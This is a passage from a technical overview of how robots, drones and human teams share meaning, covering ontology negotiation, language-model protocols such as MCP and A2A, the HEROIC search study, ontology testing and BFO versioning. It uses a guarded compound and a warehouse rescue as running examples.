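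The test allows the receiver's system to add effects of its own. This makes sense for separately designed systems, but at the compound, if accepting any request automatically takes a drone off fence duty, the conversion could pass the test and still leave the fence unguarded.

Each system's administrators have to define its message types and link them to the shared layers, unless the system only uses a standard language. Berges and colleagues built a prototype and proved that one conversion, of a query about a patient's vital signs between two health-care systems, was satisfactory. They don't report how often conversions fail in regular use.

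### Negotiating a meaning when a message fails

The methods described so far require people to prepare links before the units meet. In ontology negotiation, the machines start exchanging messages without these links and work out the meaning of a term only when a message fails. Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2006) built such a system, *ANEMONE*, for software agents that exchange news articles. Each agent represented a publisher and sorted articles under that publisher's own topics.

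The agents have three ways of communicating, and they move to a more expensive one only when they have to. They start with normal messages. If the receiver doesn't know a concept, the sender defines it in terms of concepts they already share. If that isn't enough, the sender gives examples. (Agents built on language models can also negotiate in ordinary sentences.)

In one exchange, Yahoo's agent wanted to tell the agent of another publisher, Moreover, about an article on the NBA, the American basketball league:

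1. Yahoo's agent labelled the article "Sports", the closest concept the two already shared.
2. Moreover's agent could only file this under the general heading "Article". It had a narrower topic, "Basketball", that might fit, so it asked for a more specific label.
3. Yahoo's agent sent "NBA", which Moreover's agent didn't know.
4. Yahoo's agent defined the NBA topic as a kind of sports news, but this did not determine how it was related to basketball.
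5. Yahoo's agent sent some articles that belonged under "NBA" and some that did not. Moreover's agent ran its own classifiers on them. Its basketball classifier accepted all the NBA articles and rejected 51% of the others, so the agent concluded that "NBA" was a kind of basketball.
6. Yahoo's agent sent its original message again, and Moreover's agent filed the article under "Basketball".

The second step is especially useful because it catches messages that are true but too vague. If a rescue robot reports a "hazard" and the drones' ontology distinguishes fires from gas leaks, the drones can ask which it is. To minimize such questions, the sender has to use the most specific suitable concept that both sides are known to share. If both sides already share "fire" and the robot reports only a "hazard", the drones can infer that it did not mean a fire.

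### How examples can teach the wrong meaning

In the fifth step, the receiver compares each of its own concepts with the new one, using these thresholds:

| Sender's positive examples that the receiver's classifier accepts | Negative examples it rejects | Conclusion about the receiver's concept |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | At least 75% | Same as the new concept |
| At least 75% | Less than 75% | Broader |
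| Between 40% and 75% | At least 75% | Narrower |
| Between 40% and 75% | Less than 75% | Overlapping |
| 40% or less | Any | Nothing in common |

Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2007), in *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems*, report that most of the agents' conclusions seemed correct, but Moreover's agent classified sports as having nothing in common with tennis or boxing. Its tennis classifier had accepted only 27% of Yahoo's sports articles. They suggest training the classifiers on a wider range of articles, and note that Yahoo's sports topic might not have covered tennis.

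Better classifiers would not fully solve the problem, because the last rule in the table is also flawed. Tennis is only a small part of sports, so even a perfect tennis classifier would reject most sports articles. The same could happen at the warehouse. If a third of the rescue unit's examples of hazards are fires, a perfect fire classifier would accept only that third, and the drones would conclude that no fire is a hazard.

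ANEMONE adds a prefix to each agent's concepts to prevent confusion over identical names, so two different concepts called "search" would remain separate. But once an agent has learned a wrong relation between concepts from examples, it uses that relation in later messages without asking again, which creates a new source of false agreement.

### Negotiating or agreeing beforehand

The 2007 paper compares negotiation with several ways of preparing in advance. The table applies them to the units at the warehouse.

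| Approach | Work before the units meet | Work during the mission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common ontology | All developers agree on every concept | None | Units give up categories that suit their own jobs |
| Direct links | One alignment for each pair of units | One translation per message | Developers must know which units will meet |
| Links through a shared ontology | One alignment per unit | Two translations per message | The shared ontology may lack the concepts |
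| Translation service | Someone sets up a central service | The service translates on request | Every unit must trust the service and be able to reach it |
| Negotiation | Developers train classifiers | Machines explain each concept that fails | Delays and mistakes happen during the mission |

Negotiation saves the most work when the units use only a few of their terms together. Suppose the rescue unit has 200 terms and an expert needs five minutes to link each one, or almost 17 hours in total. If only 12 of those terms cause trouble during the mission, negotiating them at 10 seconds each takes two minutes. ANEMONE took roughly that long per term to explain a concept by example on a computer of its time. But the drones would have to negotiate during the rescue, and no expert would check what they had learned.

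The 10 seconds also don't include the two months the news agents spent collecting articles, about 200 per topic, to train their classifiers. Two robot units would need pictures instead of articles, and a drone that has learned to recognise people from above may not recognise them in a photograph taken at floor level. Some concepts, such as prohibitions and goals, are hard to teach by example because a robot can't send a picture of them. The news agents only informed each other about articles, so developers would have to extend the system before units could use it for orders.

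Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend standardising whatever the developers can agree on and negotiating the rest. The two units should therefore agree beforehand on the types of message, what counts as a complete search, and terms such as *victim*, *hazard* and *no-fly zone*, where a mistake could be fatal. They could negotiate the names of local objects and places later. If the rescue unit calls a pile of rubble "the ramp", a robot can send the drones a picture of the pile and its position, and a rescuer can confirm that they have found the right one.

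## Choosing between a formal ontology, a language model and both

The drone and rescue units might not need to link or negotiate their terms if every robot ran a language model. A rescuer could say, "Check the warehouse for anyone trapped, inside and outside," and the drones' model could infer that flying over the roof is not enough. The developers could then drop the formal ontology, or keep it only for tasks that language models do badly.

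### The case for doing without an ontology

The Semantic Web was a plan to label web data with ontology terms so that software agents could use it. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov et al., 2025) reports that agents built on it mostly stayed in research prototypes and closed systems, because large groups struggled to agree on ontologies and labelling data was expensive. Language models learn much of the meaning those labels were meant to supply from ordinary text, so nobody has to write it down first.

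Language models can also handle vague orders. According to *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), early systems for commanding robots matched each ontology term to one robot routine, which took intense manual design and left no room for ambiguous intent. "Keep half an eye on the road" matches no single routine, but a model could turn it into an occasional camera sweep. Models also have less trouble with new words. If a soldier mentions a quad bike and the ontology has no such class, SAIL's server returns Not-Understood, while a language model already associates the term with a small vehicle that someone rides.

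The *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), from the standards body Ecma International, lets each agent keep its own data structure and translate to and from ordinary sentences. One agent may store its address as a host and a port, and another as a single URL, but both can work out the address from "I am running on port 8000 locally". Neither agent has to change when the other's software changes.

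The standard's own examples also show a weakness in reading messages back, which works only if the other side understands the words. In one, a registration service asks an agent whether its operations are idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. The agent replies that it can't interpret the message, and the service records the answer as "no". When the service reads its record back, the agent confirms it, although the record contains the term the agent couldn't interpret, so the two reach a false agreement in plain English. In a second example, the service's model misreads an agent that does support idempotency, and the agent corrects it.

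Fixed formats can also make a model perform worse. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared how 14 models performed when they called software tools in plain language and in a structured format. Plain language used 25.2% fewer tokens. Two models scored 0% with the structured format, mostly because they failed to produce valid JSON, a common data format. But GPT-5 did almost equally well both ways, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 percentage points lower in plain language. The advantage of plain language may therefore shrink as companies train their models to use structured calls.

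### HEROIC

A simulated search team provides the best evidence that robots can coordinate this way. *HEROIC* (Chauhan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) paired a drone with a legged ground robot and gave them a one-sentence mission, such as finding a person trapped in a warehouse. Each robot runs its own language-model loop, and the two communicate only through natural-language messages. They have no shared map or central planner.

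The drone works out its role from what its camera can detect. The greatest distance at which it can recognise something is:

R = f × h / p

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels (244.3), h is the visible height of the target in metres, and p is the smallest reliable image height (30 pixels). The drone can recognise a standing person from about 14 metres, but someone only 30% visible under rubble from about 4 metres. It can't safely fly below 6 metres, so it switches from searching for the person directly to looking for damaged buildings. It also stays near the ground robot and maps a way in if the ground robot sends a request for help.

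Chauhan and colleagues ran 158 sets of paired missions in a detailed simulator. The team reached the target in an average of 84% of missions across six types of scene, compared with 35% to 54% for five other methods.

| Scene | HEROIC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed warehouse | 82% | 21% |
| Collapsed house | 90% | 40% |
| Farm | 89% | 74% |
| Open ground | 85% | 85% |
| Hut in a forest | 83% | 88% |
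| Hiker under dense trees | 72% | 76% |

The gap is largest where the drone has to change roles. It is unclear how much natural language contributed, because the other methods also lacked role changes and HEROIC's way of ranking places to search. Chauhan and colleagues removed several components one at a time, but never replaced the natural-language messages with fixed ones.

The messages are also more structured than "natural language only" suggests. Each one opens with one of eight tags, such as LEAD, HELP or NOT FOUND, which work much like performatives. The language model reads whole messages but takes seconds to minutes per turn. A faster program, which runs once a second and controls most of the movement, reads only the tags and coordinates. In an early version, when the language model handled the final approach, the ground robot moved at only 0.05 to 0.2 metres per second, and half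 the failures were near misses. The system also has a 40-entry table of objects and their heights, which is a very small domain ontology.

Both robots ran the same software and the same model, so they were unlikely to interpret a word differently. Robots from two manufacturers would be a harder test. Chauhan and colleagues ran everything in simulation and plan to move to real robots with unreliable radio links.

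### How MCP and A2A describe what an agent can do

Most software agents built on language models use something between free speech and a formal ontology. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in 2024, connects a model to tools, which are functions that other software makes available. Each tool has a name, an optional description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists its inputs and their types. UAV3's manufacturer might describe one like this:

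```
name: watch_fence
description: Fly along a section of fence and report anyone near it.
inputs: section (text), minutes (whole number)
```

When the commander says, "Keep watch on the north side for an hour," the model reads the description, chooses the tool, and fills in "north" and 60. Software can use the schema to reject "all night" because it isn't a number of minutes. But the schema doesn't define "near" or specify whether the drone may leave early to recharge, so the model fills such gaps with its own assumptions.

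The manufacturer still has to write the code that flies the drone when the model calls `watch_fence`. This code acts as a semantic anchor, so a language model can replace the ontology's definitions but not its anchors.

Google's 2025 Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines a skill by a name, a description, keywords and optional example prompts, and calls it "largely a descriptive concept". The card can specify that a skill accepts text or images, but it has no standard field for a schema of the content.

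A2A messages have no performative either. "Can you see the north gate?" arrives as text, and the receiving model has to classify it as a question or an order. A2A handles soft directives better because an agent can reject a task or mark it as needing more input. A drone with a low battery, for example, could refuse an order or ask about it.

### Form without meaning

Critics argue that these protocols ensure only that a message is well formed. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, give the example of an agent that sends the task "book_flight" with the text "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday." The receiver can parse every field, but it doesn't know which airport the sender means or which Tuesday. It can guess, ask or refuse, and nothing in the format determines which. (Their example is a sketch. It is labelled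 A2A but has a performative, which real A2A messages lack.)

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an MCP schema can require a date and a destination for a flight-booking function, but can't ensure that both agents have the same idea of what booking a flight involves. One agent might only reserve a seat while the other expects it to pay as well. The paper surveys 18 protocols and finds that most handle delivery and format well but offer little support for clarifying a request, keeping shared context or verifying an interpretation. Developers then build these functions into prompts and custom code, which makes systems harder to connect.

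The criticism fits the Model Context Protocol (MCP) better than A2A. Yuan and colleagues rate MCP as lacking all three functions, but credit A2A with clarification, shared context and partial support for verification. The later July 2026 version of MCP lets a tool reply that it needs more input before it can finish. However, neither protocol can make an agent ask for clarification if its model assigns high confidence to the wrong reading.

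Fleming and colleagues make a similar criticism of the older agent languages. They write that the ontology field in FIPA-ACL was "merely a label", because the language could not align two agents' ontologies unless both already had the same one. HATCL inherited this problem. If the commander's query specifies `military_ont` and UGV1 has a different version, the field doesn't help UGV1 interpret "vehicles".

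The criticism is fair of the message format, but less so of the research around it. Almost 20 years before this proposal, CommOnt related message types from different systems, and ANEMONE's agents explained unfamiliar concepts to each other.

### A layer for agreeing on meaning

As a remedy, Fleming and colleagues propose two new layers on top of today's web protocols. The lower one standardises message fields and performatives. The upper one establishes what the content means, starting with a "semantic handshake":

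1. One agent lists the definitions it supports, such as version 2.1 of a travel vocabulary.
2. The other picks one that it supports too.
3. Both agree to use it, and software checks the content of every later message against it.

If the travel vocabulary requires an airport code, the software detects that "New York" doesn't specify one and sends a formal query about that field. The drone and rescue units could use the same method to check, before work starts, whether they define "search" the same way.

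Someone still has to write the shared definitions, whether as a simple schema or a full ontology in OWL. Both agents must also have these definitions, because a name and version number are only a label. This approach improves on FIPA-ACL because the agents discover a mismatch at the start and then check each message.

Fleming and colleagues tested the upper layer on general-knowledge questions with several possible readings and on flight requests that left out the airline. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet handled the ambiguous ones correctly.

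| Method | Questions | Flight requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 33% | 0% |
| Ask in free text if the model chooses to | 41% | 68% |
| Semantic layer | 51% | 72% |
| Semantic layer without the list of possible values | 35% | 72% |

The list mattered for the questions but not for the flights, because a model can detect a missing airline without a list of airlines. By the same reasoning, the drones' model could detect without an ontology that an order gives no time, but it needs a list of the compound's gates to detect that "the gate" could mean either of two. For the flights, the layer's main advantage over free-text questions was that it took one model call per ambiguous request instead of nearly three.

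The program that answered the clarifying questions always gave the right answer, but a tired commander would not always do so. Fleming and colleagues ran each test once and did not test the handshake itself.

Other designs let agents agree on a format as they communicate. In Agora, one of the protocols that Yuan and colleagues survey, agents first negotiate in natural language, then move to reusable structured routines. This is still uncommon. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) examined nine protocols and found two that negotiate schemas while running.

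### Giving a language model an ontology

A team can also use an ontology to supply a language model with facts. *Extracting Semantics* (2026) argues that knowledge about a particular robot should stay in a structured resource that people can query and verify, because a model's general knowledge doesn't cover it. For example, a model's training data wouldn't include the fact that UAV3 lost its thermal camera this morning.

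Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, built such a system for underwater vehicles. Their ontology records each vehicle's equipment and the capabilities that each type of mission requires. Rules derive a vehicle's capabilities from its equipment:

Platform(c) ∧ hasCapability(c, Localisation) ∧ PathPlanningAlgorithm(d) → hasCapability(c, PathPlanning)

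The rule is meant to classify a vehicle as able to plan paths if it can locate itself and has a path-planning algorithm on board. As printed, it doesn't connect the algorithm *d* to the vehicle *c*, so in an ontology with several vehicles, one vehicle's algorithm would give the capability to every vehicle that can locate itself.

One language model identifies the types of mission in the operator's request. A second uses the vehicle's capabilities and the mission's requirements to classify the mission as fully possible, partly possible or impossible. The test request was to map a structure and then test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. One vehicle could do both parts, one lacked the arm needed to test the anodes, and one could do neither part. Each figure below comes from five runs.

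| Correct answer | Requirements supplied? | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully possible | Yes | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Fully possible | No | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Partly possible | Yes | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Partly possible | No | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Impossible | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest benefit of providing the requirements came when the mission was partly possible and GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 40% to 100%. This case matters because an overconfident answer means sending out a vehicle that can't finish the job. Without the requirements, even when the models correctly answered "partly possible", they misidentified the missing component.

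But the requirements made two models worse when the mission was fully possible. Llama3 fell from 100% to 60%, and Qwen2.5 from 60% to 20%. Perhaps the longer list gave these models more chances to find a problem that didn't exist. Their earlier success may also have come partly from overconfidence, which gives the right answer when the vehicle can do everything.

Across the three models and three vehicles, the answers were correct in 34 of 45 runs with the requirements and in 32 of 45 without. Each model had five runs per vehicle in each condition, so even GPT-OSS's improvement could be due to chance. If the requirements had no effect, a difference that large would occur about one time in six, according to Fisher's exact test.

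Ellis and colleagues removed only the mission requirements, so their experiment also doesn't compare having an ontology with having none. A plain text list of requirements might have worked equally well. They tested only a single request. Their models were fairly small and run on a laptop, and stronger models may need less help.

Nor did they compare the second model with an ordinary program. Once the system has identified the mission and its requirements, the decision is simple. If R is the set of required capabilities and C is the set the vehicle has, that part of the mission is possible when:

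R ⊆ C

A few lines of code can check this and get the same result on every run. The language model is more useful for identifying the mission from the operator's words. Qwen2.5 did this correctly every time, and the other two models were right 87% of the time.

In later tests, GPT-OSS's plans would have completed the simple mapping mission every time, but the longer mission with anode testing only 40% of the time. GPT-OSS then carried out one four-step mapping plan in simulation without errors or human corrections. Qwen2.5 needed an average of 3.4 corrections for the same plan.

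When the model calls a function in this design, the ontology supplies fixed values, such as a structure's location, and the model supplies values that depend on conditions, such as how far away to stay. This would suit the compound well, because UAV3's software could take the north fence's coordinates from the ontology and the model could not invent them.

### Comparing the three designs

No study has tested an ontology, a language model and a combination of the two on the same human-agent team. The table therefore draws on separate studies and on how each design works.

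| | Ontology alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Detects unknown terms; makes little use of context | Uses context, but may guess when it should ask | The model proposes readings and the ontology lists the real options |
| Verification | A reasoner checks the content against the axioms | A person or another model has to check | Code checks the formal version, but the model may have translated it wrongly |
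| New terms | A developer adds each one | The model interprets many at once | The model suggests an entry and a person approves it |
| Speed | Slow to build, fast to use | Quick to start, slower per message | Fast for fixed messages, slower for speech |
| Audit | The log has defined terms | People can read the log, but not see how the model read it | The log can hold the sentence and its formal version |

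The combined design's main weakness is the translation between speech and formal terms. Suppose the commander says, "Stay well away from the village," and the model turns this into a ban on flying within 50 metres. A reasoner finds no contradiction, and the flight software enforces the ban. If the commander meant 500 metres, the drone can still fly too close to the village. Showing "No drones within 50 metres of the village" on the commander's screen gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

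A similar limit applies to new terms. A language model may be able to define "tripwire", but UAV3 can't look for tripwires if its camera can't resolve a thin wire. The ontology can record the camera's limitation, provided someone keeps the ontology up to date.

Speed also depends on the hardware. In *An Overview of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol*, Aiyagari, Babu and colleagues (2025) expect that some devices will be too weak to run a language model. Such a device may use a remote model or ask the other side to keep to a limited vocabulary. An underwater vehicle that is often out of contact can't rely on a remote model, so it would need the limited vocabulary, which its developers would have to define.

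Natural language helps with audits because people can read it. *Beyond tokens* (2026) contrasts it with exchanging models' internal vectors. The vectors carry far more information and avoid some mismatches in terminology, but people need special tools to interpret them, which makes them a poor choice for orders that someone may later have to justify. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, found that MCP only partly supports reconstructing a decision afterwards and that A2A doesn't support it. Neither protocol defines a log that reveals tampering, so the compound's developers have to add one whichever design they use.

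### Which messages suit which design

The compound's team doesn't have to use one design for every message:

- **Position, battery and other routine reports** suit fixed messages with defined terms. A language model would add delay and a chance of error.
- **Prohibitions, boundaries and cancellations** need a formal version that code can enforce, even if the commander speaks them aloud.
- **Questions about capabilities**, such as "Which drones can watch the gate after dark?", suit a model that interprets the question and a query to the ontology that answers it.
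- **Orders in ordinary speech** suit both. The model turns the order into known tasks and places, and software checks the result.
- **Descriptions of unusual events**, such as "A man by the truck keeps looking at the fence," suit a language model, because no list of classes will cover them all. The drone can attach the sentence to a fixed report with the time and place.
- **Explanations after a mission** suit both, with a model that shortens statements drawn from the ontology.

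An order can contain more than one of these. Suppose the commander says, "Watch the village tonight, but don't scare anyone." The software could handle it in these steps:

1. The language model separates the task of watching the village from the condition about not scaring people.
2. Software finds the village in the ontology, along with the existing ban on flying above it, and selects drones with thermal cameras.
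3. The ontology has no term for scaring people, so the model suggests staying at least 300 metres from any house.
4. The commander's screen shows the drones, the hours and the proposed distance.
5. The commander confirms or corrects the plan, and the log stores their words with the formal version.

If the commander was worried about searchlights and not about noise, they can say so at the fifth step, before a drone takes off.

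## Testing the layers and keeping them working

Before the compound's team relies on its ontology, the developers can run five tests, each taking more work than the last: logical consistency, answers to the listed questions, agreement between independent modellers, a round trip from the commander to the drone and back, and team performance with the ontology altered or removed. An ontology can pass any one of them and still cause misunderstandings.

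### Checking the ontology on its own

A reasoner tests consistency by looking for contradictions among the axioms. Developers can also prove consistency by constructing a model, an example situation where every axiom holds. NCOR Wiki's *BFO 2020*, a page from the National Center for Ontological Research, lists the model that proves BFO's 2020 axioms consistent. But consistency is an easy test to pass, because even an ontology with no axioms is consistent.

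Even with good axioms, an ontology may lack the terms to distinguish situations that fit the intended meaning from ones that don't. In Guarino's example, the only relation between three blocks is *on*. The axioms exclude impossible arrangements, such as two blocks that are each on top of the other, but some intended arrangements still get the same description as some unintended ones. Similarly, if *guards* is the compound's only relation between drones and fences, "UAV3 guards the north fence" could describe a drone watching the fence or one whose camera points at the sky.

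Next, the developers try the competency questions. The Industrial Ontologies Foundry (IOF), which builds ontologies for manufacturing, did this for its core layer. Its *Core Ontology, 202401 Release* (2024) gives a user story, sample data, questions and query results for each use case. The compound's developers should write down the right answers before they run the queries, or they may accept whatever the software returns. This test doesn't cover questions that nobody listed.

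Two systems can also give identical, correct answers to a question even though the answers mean different things. Guarino's *The Challenge of Semantic Integration* describes two databases with identical tables of apple varieties and quantities. One records a grower's stock of fruit and the other a producer's stock of juice. Similarly, two units might both answer "six" when asked how many drones are ready, although one counts charged drones and the other counts drones without faults.

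Two developers can test agreement by independently translating the same 20 orders into the ontology's terms and comparing the results. Differences reveal unclear definitions. In their survey of BFO experts, Stevens and colleagues had no formal way to determine the correct class, so they used agreement as a substitute for correctness. But people can agree because they share a mistake. For example, both developers might take "secure the area" to mean one flight around the compound when the commander wants a continuous watch.

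### From the commander to the drone and back

A round trip tests the semantic anchors as well as the ontology:

1. The commander gives an order in their own words.
2. Software translates it into the shared terms, and an anchor translates those into the drone's settings.
3. The drone carries out the order in a simulator.
4. Someone who has not seen the order describes what the drone did.
5. The commander compares the description with what they wanted.

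The back-translation has to start from the drone's behaviour, because translating the settings back with the same table would only reproduce the commander's own words.

Gómez-Pérez, in *Evaluating Ontology Evaluation*, reports a similar problem with ontology editors. The editors exchanged files in a common format that could not hold everything in their ontologies. Some added non-standard statements so that they could read their own files back without loss, but other editors had difficulty with those statements. Saving and reloading a file without loss in one editor therefore did not show that another editor could use it.

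A round trip also covers only the situations the developers try, so they should include difficult cases, such as a blocked path, a low battery or two conflicting orders.

### Altering or removing the ontology

The most direct test is whether the team performs better with the ontology than without it. Van Diggelen and colleagues wanted future validation methods to cover how a team develops over the long term. A useful experiment would run the same missions with four versions of the software:

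- one with the full ontology
- one with the domain ontology but no top layer
- one with some domain classes deliberately placed under the wrong top concepts
- one with the same facts in a plain text list

If misplacing the classes makes no difference, the software probably isn't using the top layer. Testing with the text list would show how much of the benefit comes from the formal structure and how much from the facts, which the underwater-vehicle study could not show.

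Biologists have made a similar comparison with the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, whose annotations link particular genes to its terms. In *A task-based approach for Gene Ontology evaluation*, Clarke, Loguercio and colleagues (2013) measured separately how changes to the ontology's structure and changes to its annotations between 2004 and 2012 affected a common analysis of gene lists. The compound's developers could likewise change the class hierarchy while keeping the recorded facts fixed, and then do the reverse.

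Such tests are uncommon. *Exploiting Users' Feedbacks* suggests that developers often skip them because it is hard to tell which results depend on the ontology and which on the application around it. *Evaluating the Emotion Ontology through use in the self-reporting of emotional responses* tested an ontology with people at an academic conference and describes its evaluation as rare.

Serious misunderstandings may also be too rare for a small trial to show whether the ontology reduces them. If it halved them from 10% of missions to 5%, researchers would need about 430 missions with each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That many missions is feasible in a simulator but hardly in the field. A good commander can also compensate for a bad ontology, for example by learning never to say "search", so that the team scores well until a new commander arrives.

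### A log of 200 messages

Once the system is in use, developers can get an easier but misleading measure from its message log. In an invented example, the team logs 200 messages in a month, and the server rejects 20 of them as not understood. To reduce rejections, the developers make the server match each unknown word to the closest concept it has. They then replay the same 200 messages in a simulator.

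| Result (invented numbers) | Original software | Software that matches unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and acted on correctly | 170 | 172 |
| Rejected as not understood | 20 | 4 |
| Accepted but wrongly acted on | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The Not-Understood rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the number of wrong actions rises from 10 to 24. Of the 16 messages that the server no longer rejects, the team members act correctly on two and wrongly on 14. For example, the commander orders UAV3 to "shadow the truck", and the server matches "shadow" to *patrol*. UAV3 accepts the order and flies up and down the road while the truck drives away. The original software would have replied Not-Understood, and the commander could have rephrased the order in a few seconds.

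With the new software, 24 of the 196 accepted messages are wrong, or about one in eight, but the replies to them look the same as the replies to the other 172. To find them, someone has to compare what the drone did with what the sender wanted. They don't have to check every message, because a random sample of 50 would contain about six wrong ones on average and would miss all 24 less than once in a thousand tries.

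In SAIL, the Not-Understood rate is also an unreliable measure of missing terms because it includes timeouts, so a bad radio link raises it. The log should therefore record the reason for each rejection and any unanswered queries.

SAIL could not yet produce such a log in 2021, because Haije and colleagues had not built the storage needed to trace decisions. They also point out that some causes never appear in a message, such as a sunset that lowers a system's detection rate and makes it miss a child playing nearby.

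### SAIL's own weak points

Besides misunderstandings, a team can have trouble with the software that carries its messages. TNO's first version of SAIL became impossible to maintain, and Haije and colleagues identify several drawbacks and risks in the second. The table lists how each problem would probably appear in use and what fixing it would require.

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy | Cost |
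|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message fields | A sighting arrives without its position | Add the field or a new message type | A developer has to request it, and the connected systems that use it need updates |
| One central server | The drones keep flying, but nobody's messages get through | Spare servers, or translation software on every device | Spare servers may hold incomplete or conflicting data; small devices need more computing power |
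| Slower than custom software | Alarms arrive late, and many modules ask one drone for the same data | Store recent answers on the server | The commander may get an old position |
| Untested plug-in modules | A module works alone but fails when connected | Test modules together before a mission | Five modules already make ten pairs to test |
| Unmaintainable first codebase | Small repairs take too long or break something else | Rebuild the software | Developers have to write and test many functions again |

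Haije and colleagues don't explain why the first codebase became unmaintainable. A likely reason is that changing one of its interdependent functions could affect several others.

Spare servers guard against failure, but they can bring back a problem of meaning if their copies are out of date. Suppose the commander extends the ban on flying above the village, and the main server fails before it has copied the change. The spare server takes over with the old ban, and a drone checking whether it may cross the village gets the wrong answer. A decentralised design would not solve this, because two groups out of contact could hold different versions of the ban.

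### When a domain term or a top term changes

Changing a domain term usually affects one mission or unit. Suppose the commander redefines *suspicious contact* from anyone within 50 metres of the fence to anyone within 100. The developers have to update the drones' anchors, any work agreements that use the term, and the links to other units' ontologies. The monthly count of suspicious contacts will rise even if nobody behaves differently.

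Changing a top term affects everyone who uses the ontology. For example, if the developers split *action* into *task* and *action*, as DUL does, every unit has to check each class it placed under *action*. Eight units with 30 such classes each would have 240 placements to check. Programs that track plans or agreements may need changes too.

BFO's move from version 1.1 to 2.0 shows how difficult this can be. NCOR Wiki's *BFO Release History* (2023) dates the two versions to 2007 and 2015. *Applying the Realism-Based Ontology-Versioning Method for Tracking Changes* (Seppälä, Smith and Ceusters, 2014) compares versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. It counts classes and subclass links, including inferred ones, as separate items, so moving one class could change several items. About 40% of the items stayed the same in all three versions. A little over a quarter were new in 2.0, and a similar share had disappeared.

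Seppälä and colleagues often had to ask BFO's developers why something had changed, because the documentation did not explain it. The developers gave different answers about whether the old term "object boundary" meant the same as a newer one. An ontology builder who had used the old term would have had little chance of converting it reliably.

The release notes from BFO (2012) for a draft of version 2 compare the draft's identifiers with those in an earlier file that other ontologies relied on. An identifier is a permanent code for a term, separate from the label people read.

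| What changed | Example | Effect on older software |
|---|---|---|
| A label moved to another class | The class "process" disappeared, and the broader "processual entity" took its label | A search by label finds the broader class without an error |
| An identifier got a new meaning | "Participates in" became "participates in at some time" | The software keeps running with the new meaning |
| An identifier disappeared | "Part of" was not in the new file | The software can't find the relation, so a developer notices |

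Like a Not-Understood reply, a missing identifier makes the failure visible. The other two changes can cause false agreement between teams that use different versions.

### The dispute over time

The draft added time to relations because a relation in OWL connects only two things, leaving no place for a date. Beverley's *Taking Time Seriously* gives the example of a vehicle that has an engine and later loses it. BFO's developers tried to solve this problem with pairs of relations, such as "has part at some time" and "has part at all times".

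Suppose UAV3 loses its thermal camera at noon. The statement "UAV3 has the camera as a part at some time" is still true in the afternoon, while the version with "at all times" is false even for the morning. The commander can't tell from either statement whether UAV3 has the camera now, so the developers would still need a record with times in it.

In *Mungall paper*, Mungall, who worked on the Gene Ontology, objected that most ontology developers had neither been consulted about the change nor asked for it. He reported that less experienced developers did not know how to use the new relations, and argued that these relations made it harder for a reasoner to find mistakes. He is one party to the dispute, but his concern about the drawbacks was reasonable. Beverley later listed retraining users, updating ontologies and rewriting code among the possible drawbacks of a rigorous treatment of time.

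BFO's developers postponed adding relations to the ontology. According to BFO's *Releases* (2019), version 2.0 contained only classes and came with a table that matched old identifiers to new ones. The Information Artifact Ontology, which supplies terms for plans and goals, then had to combine two sources. Its *Release Notes for IAO 2015-02-23 Release* (2015) describe moving to BFO 2.0 for classes and to a separate ontology for relations.

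Whether relations should specify time remained an open question for years. NCOR Wiki's *DIOWG Subgroup on BFO 2020* describes drawbacks of both approaches. In a release described by BFO (2024), the developers kept the "at some time" relations and their identifiers in a small core, but removed time from the labels. Users who need a stronger treatment of time can add an extension. This spares most users the extra complexity, but a reader who sees only the label may not realise that the relation might no longer hold.

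### Marking versions and deciding who may change them

Each release of BFO and the Information Artifact Ontology has a web address that contains its date, and a second address always leads to the latest release. BFO's developers kept version 1.1 available after they stopped updating it. The *Basic Formal Ontology* page on Ontobee, an online ontology browser, shows the 2.0 file's warning that it is "not strictly backwards compatible" with 1.1.

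The developers should add a date to ontology names such as `military_ont` in the compound's messages, and load the same dated version on every drone before a mission. If a drone always used the latest version, the meaning of its orders could change while it was in the air. When a term becomes obsolete, the developers should mark it as obsolete, keep its identifier and never give that identifier to another term.

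Different people also need authority over different layers. BFO's developers control its content, but the dispute about time shows that they depend on users, who can refuse to adopt a change. For domain ontologies in biology and medicine, the OBO Foundry reviews submissions against shared principles. OBO Foundry (2025) reports that an ontology for radiation therapy passed most of the technical review but failed the principle on identifiers. The reviewers also needed an expert in the field, because correct identifiers don't show that the medical terms are right.

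Terms can also move between layers. IOF promoted some terms from its supply-chain ontology to its core in the 2024 release. If the compound's developers move *no-fly zone* up, the group that owns the higher layer will have to approve any later change to the term's definition.

For the compound, the soldiers could add local names such as "the dog gate" themselves, and the commander could approve definitions such as *suspicious contact*. A group with a member from each unit should decide on changes to *actor*, *action* and the other top concepts, after replaying old messages to find any whose meaning would change. SAIL can't yet enforce this division because Haije and colleagues have only proposed role-based permissions, so for now the developers have to control who can edit the files. A unit that rejects a change to the top layer can keep the older version, but someone then has to maintain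 a translation between the two.
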